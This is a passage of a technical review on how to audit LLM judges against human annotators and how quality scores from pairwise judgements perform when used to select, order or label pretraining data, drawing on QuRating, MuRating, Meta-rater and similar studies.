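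Far-pair consistency is also awkward to use. A developer needs human scores to know which pairs are far apart, and a developer who has them can check the ranking directly, as Brocai and Becker recommend. A rough substitute is to present the clear-cut pairs in both orders, since those are far apart by design.

### When close pairs matter

Random errors on close pairs do little harm even near a selection cutoff, because they replace a text with another nearly as good. Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose half the pages in a corpus sound confident and half sound hesitant, with the same spread of quality in both halves, and the judge gives the confident pages an extra 0.3 of a standard deviation. The scores would still correlate at 0.99 with true quality, but a developer who kept the top-scoring 10% of pages would keep 12.6% of the confident pages and 7.4% of the hesitant ones.

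An audit of randomly chosen pairs could easily miss this, so it is worth adding pairs from around the intended cutoff.

Close pairs also matter when the verdict itself is the label, as in preference training, since no ranking averages out a mistake about two similar answers. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to become more important as judges improve, because better judges will make fewer errors on pairs that are far apart.

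### An audit against people

Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style, a small example of a human-ranked sample. In a more convincing audit, people would compare randomly chosen pairs of documents from the corpus the developer wants to label, without seeing the model's judgements.

Suppose the judge and a human annotator agree on 170 of 200 such pairs, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval is about

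$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} = 0.85 \pm 0.05,$$

so the true rate is probably between 80% and 90%. Some of this agreement is luck, because a coin would agree with the annotator half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck by measuring how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judge has covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70.$$

Its interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80.

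Chance is 50% here because the order of the texts is random, so A and B are equally likely to be right. Yes-or-no questions are often less balanced. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on 79% of items. Kappa for that question was 0.41, while a measure less sensitive to the imbalance gave 0.85. Randomised comparisons largely avoid this ambiguity.

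A high agreement rate can be misleading when errors are rare. If people reject 5% of the items in a dataset, a judge that accepts every item agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how models handle the items that people reject, rather than overall agreement.

The number of pairs needed depends on the precision required. With 50 pairs, the interval around 85% would run from 75% to 95%, and narrowing it to ±2.5 points would take nearly 800 pairs. Subgroups are usually the bigger problem. If only 20 of the 200 pairs are code, the margin of error for code is about 16 points, so a developer who cares about code has to sample more of it.

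The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. If many of them share a text or a source, the interval is too narrow. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models reconstruct scientific figures, dealt with this by resampling whole source tasks instead of individual comparisons.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human labelling at random and tuning the judge's prompt on separate data. If a developer instead keeps adjusting the prompt until it does well on the audit pairs, the prompt is partly fitted to those pairs. The paper also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. That may be enough to correct an average score, the paper's main concern, but with 30 pairs the margin of error around an 85% agreement rate is 13 points, too wide for deciding whether to trust the labels.

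### How far people agree with each other

Whether 85% is a good result depends on how often people agree about the same pairs. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, two annotators chose the same winner 72.1% of the time (kappa 0.42). A judge could reach 85% agreement with individual annotators on those pairs only by luck.

To see why, suppose a share $h$ of people prefer the more popular text in a pair. The best a judge can do is always choose the popular text, which matches a random person with probability $h$. Two random people agree with probability $h^2 + (1-h)^2$. If two people agree on a share $a$ of all pairs, it follows that a judge can agree with one person on at most

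$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

of them. For $a = 0.721$, this ceiling is 83%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having any special insight. Two people's verdicts both contain personal quirks, while an ideal judge's verdict contains none.

In the example audit, if two people agree on 75% of the pairs, the ceiling is 85% and the judge has reached it. If they agree on 95%, the ceiling is 97% and the judge is making many avoidable mistakes.

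A real judge's rate of agreement with humans often falls between the rate at which humans agree with each other and the ceiling. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), both authors labelled the same 204 comparisons and agreed on 142 (70%), which puts the ceiling at 81%. GPT-6 Luna agreed with an individual author 73.5% of the time, and with both authors on 119 (84%) of the 142 comparisons where they agreed. In *ReFigBench*, the judge matched 72.4% of decisive human choices, which was also more often than two annotators matched each other.

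*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar relationship in 14 repeated annotation studies. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A judge can therefore have low agreement with people because the question is vague, even if the judge is good.

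Some questions are clear enough that human raters agree closely. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave scores with an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human scores could hardly explain any large disagreement with a judge.

Many datasets have only one human label per item, so the ceiling can't be estimated. This is true of the comparisons in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, where the best judge, Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.49. That could be mediocre or close to the ceiling. The verdicts were stable, with fewer than 7.75% of cases changing over three runs, but stability doesn't show which it is. In a 200-pair audit, having a second person label even half of the pairs would give a rough estimate of the ceiling.

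Annotators can also agree about a quality other than the one the labels are meant to measure. Brocai and Becker point out that teachers' opinions of how readable a text is don't measure what students understand. Similarly, agreement about educational value doesn't measure training value, because measuring that requires trial training runs.

### Could the judge replace an annotator?

An agreement rate alone doesn't settle whether to use a judge instead of hiring another person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this decision. The test needs at least three annotators and, in many cases, between 50 and 100 items.

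The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the rest. Suppose three people compare two texts. Ann and Ben choose A, and Carol chooses B. If the judge chooses A, it does better than Carol on this pair, because it matches both of the others and she matches neither. For annotator $j$, let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats annotator $j$ if the data show with statistical confidence that

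$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ is included because human annotators cost more than the judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

They tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, which is the most like pairwise labelling because its experts compare two conversations. GPT-4o didn't beat any of the experts there with the basic prompt, although it matched their majority choice 68% of the time and two experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each expert had labelled only about 82 items and a model can also fail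 the test for lack of data. The models also date from 2024.

A judge can pass even when the annotator is clearly better. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough items, it can pass with $\rho^f_j = 0.70$ and $\rho^h_j = 0.85$.

A practical obstacle is that the test compares the judge with each annotator over many items, so every annotator has to label a substantial shared set. Large projects often spread the work over many people who each label only a few items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the method to this situation. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels, $R_h$, with alpha for the mixed labels, $R_m$. The judge passes if

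$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of the samples. If people's agreement is 0.40, for example, the judge may lower it by up to 0.06.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini-3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results depended heavily on the type of task. On a dataset about persuasion, agreement among people was 0.31, every judge lowered it to 0.18 or less, and none passed.

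About 100 items were often enough, but each needs at least three human labels, so the audit takes at least 300 or so labels. Questions with only two possible answers, such as pairwise judgements, need more items. The test is also meaningless when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

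A judge can pass either test by sharing the annotators' biases, or by following the majority and ignoring a smaller group with different views. If the labels have to suit several groups, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, which again requires three labels per item from every group.

### Which judgements to distrust

An audit estimates how often a judge is wrong but doesn't identify which of the 250,000 unaudited verdicts are wrong. The judge's confidence gives some indication. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, the two authors agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and on 82% of those where it was most confident. The judge therefore tended to be less confident on pairs that people also found hard.

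Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of error for each item using only the verdicts of a panel of judges. They combine three warning signs: how close the panel's pooled preference is to an even split, how uncertain each judge is or how badly its answer fits a prediction based on the other judges, and how much the answers change when the texts swap places or the instructions vary. They convert each sign to a percentile, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and calculate

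$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1 - z_1)(1 - z_2)(1 - z_3)\big]^{1/3}.$$

An item at the 50th percentile on all three signs gets a risk of 0.50. If one sign rises to the 95th percentile and the other two stay the same, the risk rises to 0.77, so a single strong warning still has a clear effect.

The table shows the panel's error rate on five benchmarks, first over all items and then over the half that each method rated least risky. The last column gives the best of four simpler measures of uncertainty.

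| Benchmark | All items | Least risky half, combined score | Least risky half, best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

Sorting the items by risk clearly helps, but a simpler measure gives most of the benefit. The remaining error is large for preferences between chat answers, at about one in five on Chatbot Arena, although some of those "errors" are probably comparisons on which people disagree.

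Ba and colleagues report that their method also finds more of the errors on which the judges agree. It can do so only if something in the judges' behaviour indicates the error. When every judge confidently but wrongly prefers the more polished text, in either order and under every set of instructions, all three warning signs stay low. An audit should therefore include some low-risk items among those it gives to human annotators.

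### Held-out accuracy of the rater

A developer who trains a rater model usually sets aside some of the judge's verdicts and checks whether the rater predicts them. The result of over 93% that Wettig and colleagues reported measures agreement with GPT-3.5-turbo, not the accuracy of the quality scores. A rater would score 100% if it perfectly copied its judge, even if that judge had a strong preference for academic prose.

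The figure also leaves out pairs the judge was unsure about, which made up 29% of the total for educational value. If the rater matched the judge's majority verdict on 60% of those, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 83%.

We also can't work out how well a rater agrees with people from its agreement with the judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs and the rater agrees with the judge on 93% of the same pairs. The rater's agreement with people could then be anywhere from 78%, if it differs from the judge only where the judge is right, to 92%, if it differs only where the judge is wrong. The rater could plausibly agree with people more often than the judge does, because training on many pairs can average out some of the judge's random mistakes. The simplest solution is to run the rater on the 200 pairs from the human audit, which requires no extra labels.

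Held-out accuracy still helps detect a rater that is too small, poorly trained or short of data. It is more informative if the developer holds out whole websites or types of text, because a random split tests the rater only on texts like those it was trained on. Even then, the held-out examples are usually single excerpts, so the accuracy doesn't show whether an average over excerpts describes a long document well.

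### Reading the texts

The last check is to read complete documents at several score levels, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Wettig and colleagues noticed the overrated pages about schools this way, after the prompt had passed the clear-cut test.

Readers should check texts from across the scale, because the top and bottom alone have the same weakness as clear-cut pairs. They could read, say, 20 texts from each of the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, separately for web pages, code and any other important source. They shouldn't know the scores, because people who know that a page scored highly can usually find a reason why it deserved to. If readers can't tell texts at the 90th percentile from those at the 50th, the scores probably don't measure the criterion for that type of text.

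Twenty texts are enough to notice common faults but not rare ones. A fault that affects 10% of the texts at a given level has an 88% chance of appearing at least once among 20, and a fault that affects 1% has an 18% chance. Finding no faults in 20 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

Readers can also compare the texts just above and just below the selection cutoff for differences other than quality. Their scores are close, so their quality should be about the same. If the pages just above the cutoff are mostly formal articles, and those just below are mostly forum posts that explain the same things equally well, the scores favour one style over the other.

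## Using the scores on pretraining data

Developers can use quality scores to select, order or label pretraining texts. Selection is by far the best tested of the three uses, and its results depend on how strictly developers apply the scores.

### Top scores or weighted sampling

The simplest rule is to take the highest-scoring texts until there are enough tokens. This makes tiny differences near the cutoff decisive, and it tends to pick texts that resemble each other. Wettig and colleagues therefore also tried weighted sampling, which favours high scores but gives every text some chance. The probability that the first draw picks text $i$, with score $s_i$, is

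$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where the sum covers the whole corpus and $\tau$ is the selection temperature. Suppose there are only three texts, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. At a temperature of 1, their chances of coming first are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, the rule turns into taking the top scores, and at very high temperatures it turns into random choice. A text leaves the pool once a draw has picked it, so no text appears twice.

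Nobody has to make hundreds of millions of draws one after another. An equivalent method is to compute

$$\frac{s_i}{\tau} + g_i, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i),$$

for every text, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the texts with the largest totals. This also shows how gentle a temperature of 2 is. Wettig and colleagues scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by 2 leaves 0.5, while the noise $g_i$ has a standard deviation of about 1.28. Noise therefore affects the selection much more than the score does.

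They kept about 11.5% of their corpus. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 11.5% of texts average 1.7 standard deviations above the corpus mean. Sampling the same share lowers that average to about 0.9 at temperature 1 and about 0.5 at temperature 2. At temperature 2, roughly a third of the selected texts score below the corpus mean.

Weighted sampling is also related to preference training. Wettig and colleagues show that, for a large enough sample, it approximates training on random text and then using reinforcement learning to make the model write higher-scoring text. If $p_D(y)$ is the probability of text $y$ under a model trained on the unselected corpus, both routes aim at

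$$p^*(y) \propto p_D(y)\, e^{s(y)/\tau}.$$

Selection therefore directly makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring text. Finding out whether the model also gets better at answering questions requires separate tests.

### What selection achieved

Wettig and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion of the 260 billion tokens in their corpus, and kept the mix of sources fixed. As a control, they reversed the scores to select the texts the rater model had marked as worst. The table shows average results over ten tasks, and random selection averaged 44.9.

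| Criterion | Top scores only | High scores, temperature 1 | High scores, temperature 2 | Low scores, temperature 2 | Lowest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 41.9 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 40.3 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 |

Selecting for educational value did best, scoring 1.8 points above random selection. A model trained on 45 billion randomly chosen tokens scored 46.8, so selecting for educational value helped about as much as training on 50% more data.

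The controls are better evidence that the labels carry information than the 1.8 points are. Models trained on the texts with the highest and lowest educational value differed by 6.4 points, though they were the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens. For writing style, training on either the best or the worst texts did worse than random selection, and sampling that gently favoured good style gave practically the same result as sampling that gently favoured bad style.

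It is hard to explain why, at a temperature of 2, favouring high educational value gained 1.8 points while favouring low educational value lost only 0.2. Perhaps mildly worse text does little damage, or perhaps chance inflated the gain. Wettig and colleagues report one result per setting, so we can't directly tell how much repeated runs would vary.

Educational value also reached the same average at every temperature, but the gains came from different tasks. With top scores only, about nine tenths of the improvement came from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, on which the model gained 9.1 and 7.0 points. It got worse at three other tasks. At a temperature of 2, the two ARC sets accounted for only about a third of the improvement, and all ten tasks improved, though some only slightly. A developer who wants a general-purpose model would probably prefer the temperature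 of 2.

Some of the smaller gains may not reflect real improvement. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 25.7 to 27.1, but guessing would score 25. Models of this size have hardly started to learn the material MMLU tests.

Selecting data by writing style gave a perplexity of 8.90, slightly better than the 8.96 from random selection. This improvement matters little, since training on 50% more random data lowered perplexity to 8.46.

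Taking only the top-scoring texts raised perplexity to between 10.5 and 11.5, depending on the criterion. The increase was largest on Wikipedia, where selecting the top texts for facts and trivia raised perplexity from 9.5 to 32.2, compared with 9.6 at a temperature of 2. The rater gives English pages higher scores, so a strict cutoff probably removed most of the Wikipedia pages in other languages.

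Combining the four criteria didn't help. A model trained on a mixture of the four sampled datasets scored 45.7, a point less than the model trained only on data selected for educational value. A quarter of the mixture was selected for writing style, which may explain the lower score.

Wettig and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 10,000 example conversations and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 1,000 requests. The educational-value model won 57.3% of comparisons with the random-selection model, and no other criterion produced a clear win. This is weaker evidence than the task results, because GPT-4's judgements may be biased towards the same kind of writing as those of the GPT-3.5 model that judged the training texts.

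### Comparisons with other filters

Random selection is an easy baseline to beat. *MuRating* compares several raters on a pool of 1.5 trillion English tokens from the web. For each rater, it trains a model of 1.2 billion parameters on the 200 billion tokens with the highest scores. The random baseline uses 300 billion tokens.

| Selection method | Source of the labels | Average over 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
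| AskLLM | Single-text scores for usefulness in pretraining | 47.8 |
| QuRating rater | Pairwise judgements of educational value | 48.3 |
| Random, 50% more data | None | 48.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Single-text scores for educational value | 49.5 |
| DCLM classifier | Similarity to trusted examples | 50.2 |
| MuRating rater | Four sources of ratings, merged into pairwise labels | 51.2 |

Random selection beat the QuRating rater in *MuRating*, but the random baseline had 50% more data. Wettig and colleagues had found that selecting by educational value roughly matched such a baseline. The two studies therefore agree fairly well. *MuRating* has no random baseline with an equal number of tokens, so it doesn't show whether one would have beaten any of these raters.

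The rest of the table is less favourable to pairwise labels. The DCLM classifier, a simple, fast text classifier whose labels involve no judge, beat the QuRating rater by 1.9 points. However, the comparison used each rater's top-ranked texts, and Wettig and colleagues had argued against using their scores this way. In their own runs, selecting the top scores for educational value gave the same average as sampling, but their corpus was smaller and cleaner.

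The MuRating rater beat DCLM, the best of the raters it combines, by 1.0 point. Averaging the four single-text scores might have done as well, but *MuRating* doesn't include that comparison.

The same project tested selection in 18 languages. Random selection, again with 50% more data, averaged 48.7 on 11 multilingual tasks. A rater trained on GPT-4o's direct comparisons of multilingual texts reached 49.2, and the MuRating rater reached 51.0. A variant that translated non-English texts into English before judging them scored 50.0. So labelling English web pages and translating the pairs worked better than labelling texts originally written in each language. However, many of the tests were translated from English, which may favour a rater whose preferences were learned from English text.

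A larger run trained two models of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Only the multilingual part of the data, 16.5% of the total, differed between them. The model trained on the MuRating rater's selection scored 57.2, and the one trained on the selection based on direct GPT-4o comparisons scored 56.2. Both raters learned from pairwise labels and there was no random baseline, so the result supports MuRating's way of making such labels over direct GPT-4o comparisons, but doesn't show whether selection by pairwise labels helps at 7 billion parameters.

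In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a separate comparison closer to the original experiment. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from SlimPajama, the corpus from which Wettig and colleagues had also drawn their training data.

| Selection method | Average over 8 tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.78 |
| QuRating, required expertise | 45.29 |
| Random, twice the data | 45.70 |
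| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 45.76 |
| QuRating, writing style | 45.83 |
| QuRating, facts and trivia | 46.05 |
| QuRating, educational value | 46.16 |
| Meta-rater, 25 scores combined | 47.01 |

Selecting by educational value again worked best among the four criteria, and this time it beat training on twice as much randomly selected data. It also beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which had done better than it in *MuRating*. All four QuRating criteria did worse than random selection on the two reading-comprehension tasks, where the FineWeb-Edu classifier did better.

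Zhuang and colleagues' result for writing style is hard to reconcile with the original result from Wettig and colleagues. Both studies used the same rater, models of the same size and the same three sets of science questions. Selecting for style lowered the average score on those questions by a little under a point in the original study, even with gentle sampling, but raised it by 4.35 points in the later one. If a result can change this much between two similar set-ups, a half-point difference between two raters in a single study is weak evidence that one is better.

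The studies therefore don't show whether a developer should collect comparisons or grades, because the judges, criteria, rater models and sometimes the selection rules all differ. The closest to a direct test comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who wrote a criterion called professionalism as a more detailed version of required expertise and had Llama-3.3-70B grade texts on it from 0 to 5. Selecting data by those grades gave a score of 45.26, and selecting by pairwise labels for required expertise gave 45.29. These results suggest that the format matters little, although the judge, the rater and the length of text that the rater could read also differed. A proper test would have one judge both grade and compare the same texts at equal cost, train identical raters on the two sets of labels, and repeat each pretraining run several times.

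Zhuang and colleagues got their best result by combining scores. They trained 256 tiny models on data chosen with random weightings of 25 scores, fitted a statistical model that predicts the loss from the weights, and used the weights with the lowest predicted loss. QuRating's educational value score received the largest weight, 5.6%, while its writing style score received 0.05%. A plain average of all 25 scores did much worse, at 44.65. Because the weights are based on the small models' losses, this method relies less on guesses about which criterion matters.

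### Adding pairwise scores to a filtered corpus

Developers rarely start with unfiltered text, so it matters whether pairwise scores are useful on an already filtered corpus. Garrod and colleagues tested this on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages with high single-text scores for educational value. They used their rater to score 322 million documents for factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure, and kept the documents above the median on all three, which were about 16% of the total. If the three scores were unrelated, 12.5% would have passed, so the criteria overlap only modestly.

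They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 45 billion tokens, 70% from the web and the rest mathematics and code. The average over nine tasks rose from 38.1% with ordinary FineWeb-Edu to 39.0% with the filtered version. A variant created by accident, with a stricter threshold for pedagogical structure and looser ones for the other two scores, reached 39.6%.

These gains are modest and come from single runs. The accidental rule beat the intended one by 0.6 points, about two thirds of the intended rule's gain over the baseline, so either the thresholds matter a lot or the runs are noisy. Scores on ARC and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose by roughly three to five points, while scores on the MMLU tests hardly changed. Deduplication may also account for part of the improvement, because the filtered texts came from a version of FineWeb-Edu with extra duplicates removed, while the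 baseline used the ordinary version.

### Larger models

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence on larger ones conflicts. In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters improved results by 1.4% and 2.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.5% and 1.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Neither filter uses pairwise labels. The larger model also had a different design, in which only part of the network handles each token, so its size may not explain the smaller gains. Selecting for quality and diversity together beat selecting for quality alone, which fits Wettig and colleagues' preference for sampling.

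Zhuang and colleagues found no such decline. Their combined score gained 3.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 1.7 at 3.3 billion and 3.1 at 7.2 billion. But the 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on random data scored 52.1, below the 53.0 of the 3.3-billion-parameter model, despite having 50% more data. Something probably went wrong with that baseline, which would make the last gain look bigger than it is.

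### What scoring costs

Wettig and colleagues used 520 GPU-hours to score their corpus and 200 for each training run, so scoring the data and training one model takes 720 GPU-hours. Training on 50% more random data gives the same task results in about 300. Once the corpus is scored, selection saves about 100 GPU-hours per run, so the total saving exceeds the scoring time from the sixth run onward. These figures exclude the $2,820 for the judge's answers and the compute used to train the rater.

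A formula in *Introspective X Training* extends the calculation to other sizes. The total number of arithmetic operations is

$$C = 6\,M_{\text{train}} N_{\text{train}} + 2\,M_{\text{label}} N_{\text{label}},$$

where $M$ counts parameters and $N$ counts tokens. The first term is the usual estimate for training. The second covers the model that labels the data, which needs fewer operations because it only has to process the text. For QuRating the formula gives $6.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations for scoring and $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ for a training run, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio of GPU-hours was 2.6, so the formula is a good guide.

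If selection is worth 50% more data, it saves half a training run, or $3\,M_{\text{train}} N_{\text{train}}$ operations. Scoring then pays for itself in a single run when

$$3\,M_{\text{train}} N_{\text{train}} > 2\,M_{\text{label}} N_{\text{label}}.$$

With the QuRating rater and corpus, a model of 3 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens would pass this test. But it would have to use 31% of the corpus instead of 11.5%, which would include many texts with lower scores. Selecting as strictly as before would require a larger pool, which takes more compute to score. Selection may also help less as training gets longer, as Mohri and colleagues found for other filters.

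A developer can instead use a smaller rater. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has 110 million parameters, so it needs about a twelfth of the computation per token. Garrod and colleagues, however, used a 4-billion-parameter rater, which was larger than the model they were training. Scoring took about 2,300 GPU-hours, six times as many as one of their training runs, and the gain was about one point. This much scoring would make sense only if many developers used the scores or if one of them trained a much larger model.

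Published estimates of the computation needed for scoring need checking. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that running the QuRating rater takes about a quarter as much computation as one of their training runs. But by the formula, scoring their 627 billion tokens with a 1.3-billion-parameter rater takes about seven times as much computation as that run.

### Changing the order of training

To test the effect of training order, Wettig and colleagues took the 30 billion tokens they had selected at random and sorted them by required expertise. The model trained from low to high expertise scored 45.5 on the ten tasks, the model trained from high to low scored 45.4, and the model trained in random order scored 44.9.

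Opposite orders gave nearly the same gain, which is odd if a model should learn easy things first. Perhaps it helps to train on texts of similar difficulty close together. But the orders followed the scores only very loosely. Wettig and colleagues used the order in which they had drawn the texts when sampling at a temperature of 2, which adds so much noise that a text's position has a correlation of only about 0.36 with its score.

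Chance may be the better explanation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one order gained 2.1 points and the other lost 2.3. Repeating the baseline with several random orders would show how much the average varies by chance. If it varies by half a point, many of the smaller differences between selection methods could also be due to chance.

A fixed score also can't reflect what the model has already learned. *OPUS* (2026) instead reselects data at every training iteration.

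### Labelling texts instead of dropping them

The third use is to keep every text and label its quality for the model being trained. In *Introspective X Training*, researchers mostly at NVIDIA had Qwen3-30B-A3B grade each text from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, facts and concision, and then overall. They converted the overall grade into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label in front of the text. They then trained a new model to predict the label and the text together. At test time, putting a label in front of the question prompts the model for output of that quality.

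These labels come from scoring each text on its own. The project used pairwise judgements only for some of its fine-tuning data, so its pretraining results show what quality labels can do but don't test the pairwise method.

The researchers trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens. They labelled only two collections, one of mathematics and one of code, which made up about 15% of the data.

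| Test | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
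| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

The average gain of 5.6 points is much larger than any gain from selection, though the models, data and tests are too different for a fair comparison. Scores on the four mathematics and programming tests rose by 9.8 points on average, and scores on the other four by 1.3. In further experiments, which continued training existing models, labelled training reached the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for labelling.

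Judging takes little computation because the judge uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. By the formula above, reading the two labelled collections takes about 2% as much computation as the training run, and reading all the data would take about 13%. These figures don't include the computation the judge uses to write out its reasoning.

The gain depends on using a label at test time. Without one, the models trained on labelled data performed about as well as the ordinary models. So the labels seem to help mainly by letting a user ask for better output, and a developer who adopts the method has to supply a label whenever the model is used.

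The researchers also chose the label by trying the candidates on the tests themselves, which inflates the results. They gave the ordinary model the same choice, but that only partly solves the problem, because labels have more effect on a model that has learned to use them. Another experiment, which replaced the labels with short written critiques, shows how much the choice can matter. A model that had never trained on critiques averaged 46.8 with the best of the five labels and 49.6 with the best of 50 critiques. The model with critiques in its training data reached 55.7.

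Labels can also change the output in unwanted ways. On the standard version of MBPP, one model scored 49.6 without a label, 21.8 with "high" and 25.3 with "low". The score fell with "high" mainly because the model gave functions longer, more descriptive names, and the test rejects a function whose name doesn't match. The model used the wrong name in 58% of its answers with "high", compared with 4% without a label. When the name was right, its programs passed slightly more often than without a label. The researchers therefore changed the test to supply the name.

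Results were mixed for a stronger model of 12 billion parameters that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. After further training on code, its HumanEval score was 10.3 points higher with labels than with ordinary training, but its MBPP score was 4.7 points lower. Further training on mathematics lowered its GSM8K score from 92.1 to 78.3 with ordinary training and to 87.5 with labels, so labels reduced the loss by 9.2 points.

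The experiments also don't compare labelling with selection. Every baseline trained on the same texts without labels, and none dropped the texts that the judge had graded "low". A developer who already has quality scores therefore can't tell from these results whether labelling the weak texts works better than removing them.

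## Testing whether judged quality predicts what a model learns

Only training runs can show whether labels that agree more closely with people's judgements also produce better models. Few researchers have compared training results with human ratings of the same kind of text.

### Human ratings and trained models

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *DataComp-LM*, the project that produced the DCLM classifier. They took 499 random web documents that had passed rule-based filters and asked 16 AI graduate students and professors whether each one belonged in a pretraining corpus. The researchers asked raters to consider usefulness for training and gave them a link to a list of the tests that would be used to evaluate the trained models. Three people rated each document. Pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three raters agreed on 281 documents.

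Li and colleagues then measured how well various filters matched the majority ratings, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on roughly the top 15% of documents under each filter. They measured agreement as the chance that a filter scores a random accepted document above a random rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a single text would be useful for training, agreed best with people, at about 82%. The model trained on its selection scored about 28.5 on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on the selections of several simple classifiers based on words and word pairs scored above 31. Of these classifiers, the ones that produced the best and worst models both agreed with people about 73% of the time, so a developer could not have used agreement with human ratings to choose between them.

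Li and colleagues also found no visible relationship on most individual tasks, even when they used only the 281 documents with unanimous judgements. They suspect that people choose collections with too little variety, but they didn't test this.

The study doesn't show that agreement with people is harmful. In the project's main comparison of filters, AskLLM scored 28.6, compared with 27.5 for no model-based filter and 30.2 for the best word-based classifier. The study also tested only one judge, which graded texts one at a time, and the researchers could not explore how much results vary between runs. But the raters answered almost exactly the question a developer cares about, and their answers still didn't identify the better filters. Similarly, in QuRating, high agreement on writing style brought almost no gain.

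Agreement can also be poor on texts whose style misleads a rater model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its five-point scale. Depending on the rater, 5% to 7% of the pages moved from a score of 2 or less to a passing score of 3. People then graded 100 pages, mostly those with large score changes, and gave them 0.77 points less than the judge whose labels such raters are trained on.

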